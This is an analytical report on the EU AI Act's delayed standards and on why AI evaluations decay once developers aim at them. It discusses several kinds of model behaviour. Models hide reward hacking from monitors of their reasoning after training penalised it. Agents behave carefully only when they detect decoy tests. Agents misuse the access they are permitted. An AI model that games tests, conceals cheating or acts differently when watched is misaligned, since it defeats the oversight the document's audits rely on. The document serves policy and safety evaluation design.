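Companies were supposed to have harmonised standards before the high-risk rules applied. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed both that deadline and an extended one of August 2025.

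Smith, who chairs an industry consortium on AI quality, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, limited resources and the need for agreement within one of the largest European standards committees in memory. He also points out that the EU asked for standards in areas with no state of the art, and committees cannot write down an agreed measurement method if nobody has developed one.

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes. Normally a committee drafts a standard, national members and others comment on it in a public enquiry, and the members then hold a formal vote. The boards made two changes:

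- A small group of experts who were already active on the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts, then show them to the working groups for final comments.
- If the public enquiry produced a positive result, the bodies would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version.

The standards were meant to be ready by the end of 2026. By 21 October, the Official Journal had cited only EN 18286, the quality management standard, and the rest were still in development.

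In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the law's high-risk rules until six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with final dates in case that never happened. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, rejected this plan and set fixed dates. Companies now know when the rules will start, but the rules can no longer start sooner if the standards are ready early.

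The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It delayed them by 16 months for listed uses and by 12 months for regulated products. The delay also widened the exemption for older systems, because it covers systems launched before the rules apply. A recruitment system launched in November 2027 will now be exempt until its design changes significantly, whereas under the original timetable it would have had to comply from its first day.

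The standards could still miss the new dates. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that the Commission is drafting guidelines in case they do. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the EU has only given itself more time.

### Speed or consensus

A law without standards is expensive to follow. Smith gives the example of EU cybersecurity rules for radio equipment. Until harmonised standards arrived in 2025, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for costly outside assessments instead of checking their own products. Delay also means that the public waits longer for protection while more systems qualify for the exemption. Standards are slow to write in other fields too. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation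 pressures* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four.

The case for consensus is that private bodies write the standards, yet companies that follow them are presumed to comply with the law. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting of AI standards and that the public cannot find out who the experts work for. When the group asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission said it had no documents showing them.

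The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that standard-setting is a private, consensus-based activity in which its officials only observe and advise. It stressed that it reviews each finished standard before giving it legal effect. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, but called on the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

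CEN and CENELEC kept the public enquiry when they shortened the procedure. But if they skip the vote, objections raised in the enquiry cannot change the first version to gain legal force. This matters more because revisions can be slow. Smith notes that a European cement standard has been under revision for more than a decade.

Skipping a vote is easier to defend for a standard on keeping records, which a committee can correct later with little trouble, than for one that sets how to measure accuracy.

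### Models that keep changing

A developer can change a hosted AI model every week, while an aircraft type changes every few years. If every update counts as a significant change, the developer will never finish testing. If only large updates count, the developer can avoid the tests by dividing a large update into small ones. A standard can prevent this by requiring the developer to compare each update with the last fully tested version, instead of the version just before it.

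The size of an update is also a poor guide to its effect. One new line of instructions may cause agents to look for passwords, and a new tool can give an unchanged model access to a hospital's systems. A standard should therefore count changes to instructions, tools and permissions as updates, along with changes to the model.

The AI Act usefully lets providers of new high-risk systems that continue to learn describe planned changes in the initial assessment, and those changes do not later count as substantial modifications. An auditor could then check whether an update stayed within the plan. The plan has to be specific, since one that lists "improvements to performance" would allow almost any change.

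### Models that nobody can recall

Airworthiness directives depend on regulators knowing who operates each aircraft and being able to ground it. A company that runs a model on its own servers is easier to regulate this way, because it can fix or withdraw every copy at once. But once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone may have a copy. The developer can publish a safer version but can't make people install it or stop them from removing its safeguards.

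The Omnibus acknowledges this difficulty in its new bans on sexual images. When people get round a system's safeguards, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures, and a recital takes into account how the provider distributed the system, including by open-source release. This is sensible because a provider can do only so much after release, but it makes testing before release more important. Testers should assume that some users will remove the safeguards.

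Anyone who runs a downloaded model can still have their own duties. A company that uses it to serve customers can install a gateway as easily as the original developer could. Responsibility for modified copies is harder to assign. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and most fine-tuning uses far less.

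### A timetable for the developer

The committee gives the developer a year to make its existing agents meet the standard. It excuses the developer from producing training records that do not exist if the developer says which are missing and offers other evidence.

| Time after the standard takes effect | What the developer must do |
| --- | --- |
| At once | Stop deleting logs, test results and training records, and report confirmed breaches |
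| 1 month | Send all traffic through the gateway and remove passwords and files that tasks do not need |
| 3 months | Give agents copies of the files they need instead of logins to customers' systems, wherever the task allows |
| 6 months | Test the version in use, list the missing training records and submit substitute evidence |
| 12 months | Show an outside auditor that the agents stay within one breach per million tasks, or cut off their access to outside systems |

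The duty to preserve records comes first because nobody can recreate a deleted log later. The three-month step addresses misuse of permitted systems, for which the developer still has no tested control. An agent that receives a copy of a customer's invoices has no login that would open the payroll.

The committee can estimate the effect of waiting. The developer's best estimate was 4.7 breaches a month, of which 3.3 were misuses of permitted systems. If nothing improved for a year, there would be about 56 breaches, 44 more than the limit allows. If one breach in 120 is serious, there is about a 30 per cent chance that at least one of those 44 would be. If the three-month step stopped all misuse of permitted systems, which is optimistic, the year's total would fall to about 27.

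Updates during the year follow separate rules. The developer can install an urgent security repair immediately and test it within two weeks. It must test a new tool or new instructions before customers use them. A newly trained model gets no transition period and must meet the whole standard, including its requirements for training records.

Suppose the developer also released the weights of an earlier model, and other companies run agents on it. The developer must warn the users it can reach, publish a repaired version and stop distributing the faulty one. If the standard covers any of those companies directly, they get the same timetable. Someone who runs a few hundred tasks a month at home is below the coverage threshold and may never hear of the warning.

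## Keeping a measure useful once developers aim at it

The developer has a year to show that its agents cause at most one breach per million tasks, and its engineers will spend much of that year trying to improve the agents' results on the staged tests. Some of their changes will prevent breaches, but others may improve only the score. The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. The idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it is now known as Goodhart's law.

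The law does not always hold. A carmaker that fits better brakes to pass a stopping test also makes its cars stop sooner on the road. A measure starts to fail when raising the score is easier than improving what it is meant to measure.

### Luck, overshooting and gaming

The first way to get a better number is by luck. Suppose the team trains 20 versions of its agents and runs each through the 3,000 staged tasks. All 20 versions really break in once in 1,000 tasks, so each should cause about three breaches in the test. But any one version has a 5 per cent chance of causing none, and the chance that at least one of the 20 has a clean record is:

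1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If the team picks the version with the best score, it will probably have a perfect result to show the auditor and an agent that causes 1,000 breaches a month, even though nobody has cheated. Testing the chosen version again on new tasks would usually reveal the mistake.

A measure can also track a goal over part of its range and then stop tracking it. Suppose a chatbot refuses 60 per cent of dangerous requests. Training it to refuse 90 per cent probably makes it safer. To reach 100 per cent, it may have to refuse anything that resembles a dangerous request, including a nurse's question about how much paracetamol is an overdose. The refusal rate rises, but patients are worse off. Testing the chatbot on new dangerous requests would not reveal this, so the tester needs a second measure, such as the rate of wrong refusals, which China's standard limits.

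The third way is deliberate gaming. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. An AI developer could do the same by training its agents to be careful whenever a computer looks like a decoy. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, point out that a model can also learn to do this without being instructed to. Accidents can also inflate scores. The paper notes that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 disclosed that parts of several benchmarks had got into the training data by mistake, so a high score could partly reflect memory. The score is unreliable whether or not the developer meant to inflate it, although intent matters to a regulator deciding on a fine.

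### A penalty on written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. For example, a model repairing a program might write that it will change the tests so that the faulty program passes. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not want.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report on the model. It was a small run and not part of any production model. Over the course of training:

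- terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning
- features of the solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent
- the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 per cent as those features, every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, would become 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while a monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a 61 per cent improvement.

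Google compared this with a similar run in which the process that set the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in other models. Still, the reasoning was a useful warning sign only while nobody trained the model to make it look better. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

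The finding also affects how to read reports that models are cheating less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. An auditor should ask how the testers recognised cheating, because altered test files are better evidence than the model's own remarks.

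### Safety scores that follow capability

Some safety scores improve even if the developer does no safety work, because they rise whenever a model becomes more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how common this was among the benchmarks of the time:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as school mathematics and common sense.
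2. They calculated the weighted combination of those scores on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100 per cent means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −100 per cent means the reverse order.

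In every row below, a higher score on the benchmark means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33% |
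| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts meant to get round its safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | It does not simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biology section | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

The first three safety benchmarks followed capability at least as closely as the capability benchmarks did, whose average correlation was 67.5 per cent. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely reflected capability. They call it "safetywashing" when someone presents a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

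A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be valid, since a more capable model may really be less prone to falsehoods. But a higher TruthfulQA score is poor evidence that the developer did anything specifically for safety. If a standard set a pass mark on TruthfulQA alone, a developer could reach it by training a larger model, which would probably also contain more information about biological weapons, so the overall danger might rise.

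How a score is calculated can matter as much as what it is meant to measure. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right nine times out of ten and always reports 90 per cent. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, gives them 0.25 and 0.09 because it also rewards accuracy. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure of calibration error alone. A standard on calibration should therefore use calibration error.

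Benchmarks can also become measures of general capability as models improve. ANLI, a test of language understanding, consists of questions chosen because they fooled the best models of its time. By 2024 its scores had an 81.5 per cent correlation with capability, and Ren and colleagues could hardly distinguish it from a general ability test.

Instructions for using a benchmark offer little protection against misuse. The bias benchmark BBQ includes questions whose answers are clear from the text, for comparison with its ambiguous ones. Scores on the clear questions mostly follow a model's capability, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported them as a safety result.

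These correlations come from older models that ranged from very small to fairly large. Correlations among today's leading models, which are closer in ability, could be lower. Ren and colleagues want designers to report the correlation for every new safety benchmark and to recheck it as training methods change. A standard could require both, since the calculation needs only scores that developers already collect.

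### A capability test that runs out of hard tasks

METR's best-known metric has a different problem, which is that models outgrow it. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. The metric measures capability, so a standard could use it to decide which models to examine, but not to show that a model is safe.

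Testers can estimate a model's horizon well only if they have enough tasks that it fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long those would take a person.

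Longer tasks are expensive. If METR paid two specialists to attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, the work would take 3,200 hours and, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, could easily cost more than a million dollars. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that pace, horizons grow tenfold in a year, so the tasks would have to be ten times as long and the same exercise would take 32,000 hours.

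Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, which are also the easiest for developers to train on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. METR has begun to include such work. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People have to grade tasks like this, which brings back the problem of graders who disagree.

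The measure may therefore reflect performance on the test's tasks better than performance on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. He reports that, at an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because the tasks differ and METR did not measure those horizons directly, but a gap that large is a good reason to check what a measure still tracks.

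Outside analysts have found some of METR's results more dependable than others. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long people need for each task. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A measured horizon of 12 hours could actually be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Because of this possible error, a rule that applied above a fixed number of hours would be unreliable. Requiring a review whenever the horizon doubled would be more dependable.

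Even a doubling of the time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

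Replacing the tasks also makes it harder to compare results over time. METR previously estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at about tenfold a year. The increase may be due partly to newer models and partly to the new tasks. As with a reworded capability threshold, a standard should therefore require developers to run the old and new versions of the test on the same models.

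### Why new tests are not enough

When a test stops being useful, researchers usually build a harder one. Gasser and colleagues accept that this is necessary but argue that it treats each failure as a separate technical fault. In their view, the failures all happen because companies compete on the tests and adapt their models to them, which gradually makes each new test less useful too.

One proposal is that the bodies that oversee AI should examine their own tests as closely as they examine AI systems. First, rules should specify who takes part in a decision and what counts as evidence of harm, so that people can notice when a target number is the wrong one. Second, overseers should use several measures and not merge them into one score. For a hiring system, one measure could cover how well it identifies suitable candidates, another whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and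 a third whether its results hold for new kinds of applicant. Third, when a measure fails, overseers should study why.

For that last part, Gasser and colleagues borrow a distinction from the management theorist Chris Argyris. Suppose the developer's agents learn to recognise decoy computers. In single loop learning, the team builds more realistic decoys. In double loop learning, it also asks why it expected staged tests to predict real behaviour, and may decide to spend more on reviewing real tasks. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 NIST report which found that monitoring after release was much less developed than testing before it. Without such monitoring, nobody can tell whether the earlier tests still predict real behaviour.

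The essay is right about the common cause but overstates the case by calling decay inevitable. The stopping test has lasted because better brakes are the easiest way to pass it. The essay also claims that nothing stands between an evaluation and the model's adaptation to it. That is true only if the results influence training, and a developer can keep some tests away from its training team. The essay argues mainly from examples and offers no evidence that an organisation devoted to evaluating evaluations would work. It acknowledges that existing institutions can't yet operate this way. A rule about who meets and what they discuss is also easy to satisfy on paper.

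### Defences and their costs

| Defence | What it helps against | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden tests, with new tasks each time | Memorised tasks and lucky selection | Outsiders can't check the tasks, and results from different rounds are harder to compare |
| Several measures that fail for different reasons | Improving one number at the expense of something else | More testing, and arguments when the results conflict |
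| Measures used only for monitoring | Training that removes the warning sign but not the fault | The regulator can't attach a penalty to the reading itself |
| Scheduled reviews | Gradual wear that nobody is looking for | Staff time, and a fault may wait until the next review |
| Expiry dates | Tests that stay in use out of habit | A gap if the replacement is late |

To fix a fault, a developer needs to see how its agents failed a hidden test, but once it has seen a task, that task is no longer hidden. The auditor can give the developer the failed tasks, move them to a practice set and write new hidden ones. Yu and colleagues also recommend checking whether test material has leaked into training data and tracking how long a test remains valid.

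Using several measures helps only if they don't share a weakness. Gasser and colleagues recall that NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in 1990 with a misshapen mirror. The contractor had tested the mirror, but with badly calibrated instruments and no effective independent check. More tests with the same instruments would have produced the same error. Likewise, three staged tests that all use recognisable decoys are little better than one.

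Measures used for monitoring are the hardest to protect, because people who see a bad reading want to act on it. If a regulator fines companies whose models write about cheating, the companies have a reason to train their models not to write about it. A bad reading should instead start an investigation, and any penalty should depend on its findings.

Gasser and colleagues want every major evaluation framework to expire unless somebody shows that it still works. The replacement may arrive late, however, as the EU's harmonised standards did. A standard can reduce the harm from such a delay by letting only the test expire and keeping the limit in force. The developer must then find other evidence that it stays within the limit.

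### When to revise the developer's tests

The committee keeps the limit of one breach per million tasks, because it came from a judgement about tolerable harm and not from a test. The staged tests expire after six months. By then, at the pace METR reports, agents will handle tasks about three times as long as they could when the team wrote the tests.

The developer may keep its 27,000 staged attempts for practice. Twice a year, the auditor writes 3,000 new attempts that the developer has not seen. The developer may also use its agents' written reasoning to look for misuse, but may not train the agents on what the monitor finds there. Any of the following starts a review before the scheduled one:

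| Evidence | What it may mean |
| --- | --- |
| The barrier stops every practice attempt but fails in two or more hidden ones | The developer has fitted its controls to the practice attempts |
| The share of blocked attempts that agents mention in their reasoning falls by ten percentage points | Training has affected the warning sign |
| Staged results improve for a year, but the estimated number of real breaches per task does not fall | The staged tests no longer resemble real work |
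| Every developer passes without a single failure | The problem is solved, or the test has become too easy |
| Hidden attempts turn up in training data | Somebody leaked them |

The first trigger is two failures because a single one could easily be bad luck. If the hidden attempts are no harder than the practice ones, each failure has a one-in-ten chance of being among the hidden attempts, which make up 3,000 of the 30,000. The chance that two failures are both among them is only one in 100.

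For the second trigger, the gateway counts blocked attempts independently of what the agents write. Suppose it blocks 400 attempts in a month and the agents mention 90 per cent of them. Chance alone would rarely move that share by more than about four points from one month to the next, so a fall of ten points needs another explanation.

If every developer passes, the committee has the result it hoped for, so it should not automatically make the test harder. It should first pay outside testers to look for new ways to get past the safeguards. If they find none, the test can stay as it is.

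Suppose that at the first review the barrier again stops all 27,000 practice attempts but fails in 9 of the 3,000 hidden ones. If agents make up to 1,000 attempts a month, as the safety case allows, that rate could mean about three breaches a month, and the limit is one. The auditor finds that engineers had blocked the practice decoys' addresses one by one. The safety case reopens, and the affected agents lose their access to outside systems. The committee adds a rule that a repair must work on computers the engineers have never seen, and the auditor starts writing the next 3,000 attempts.
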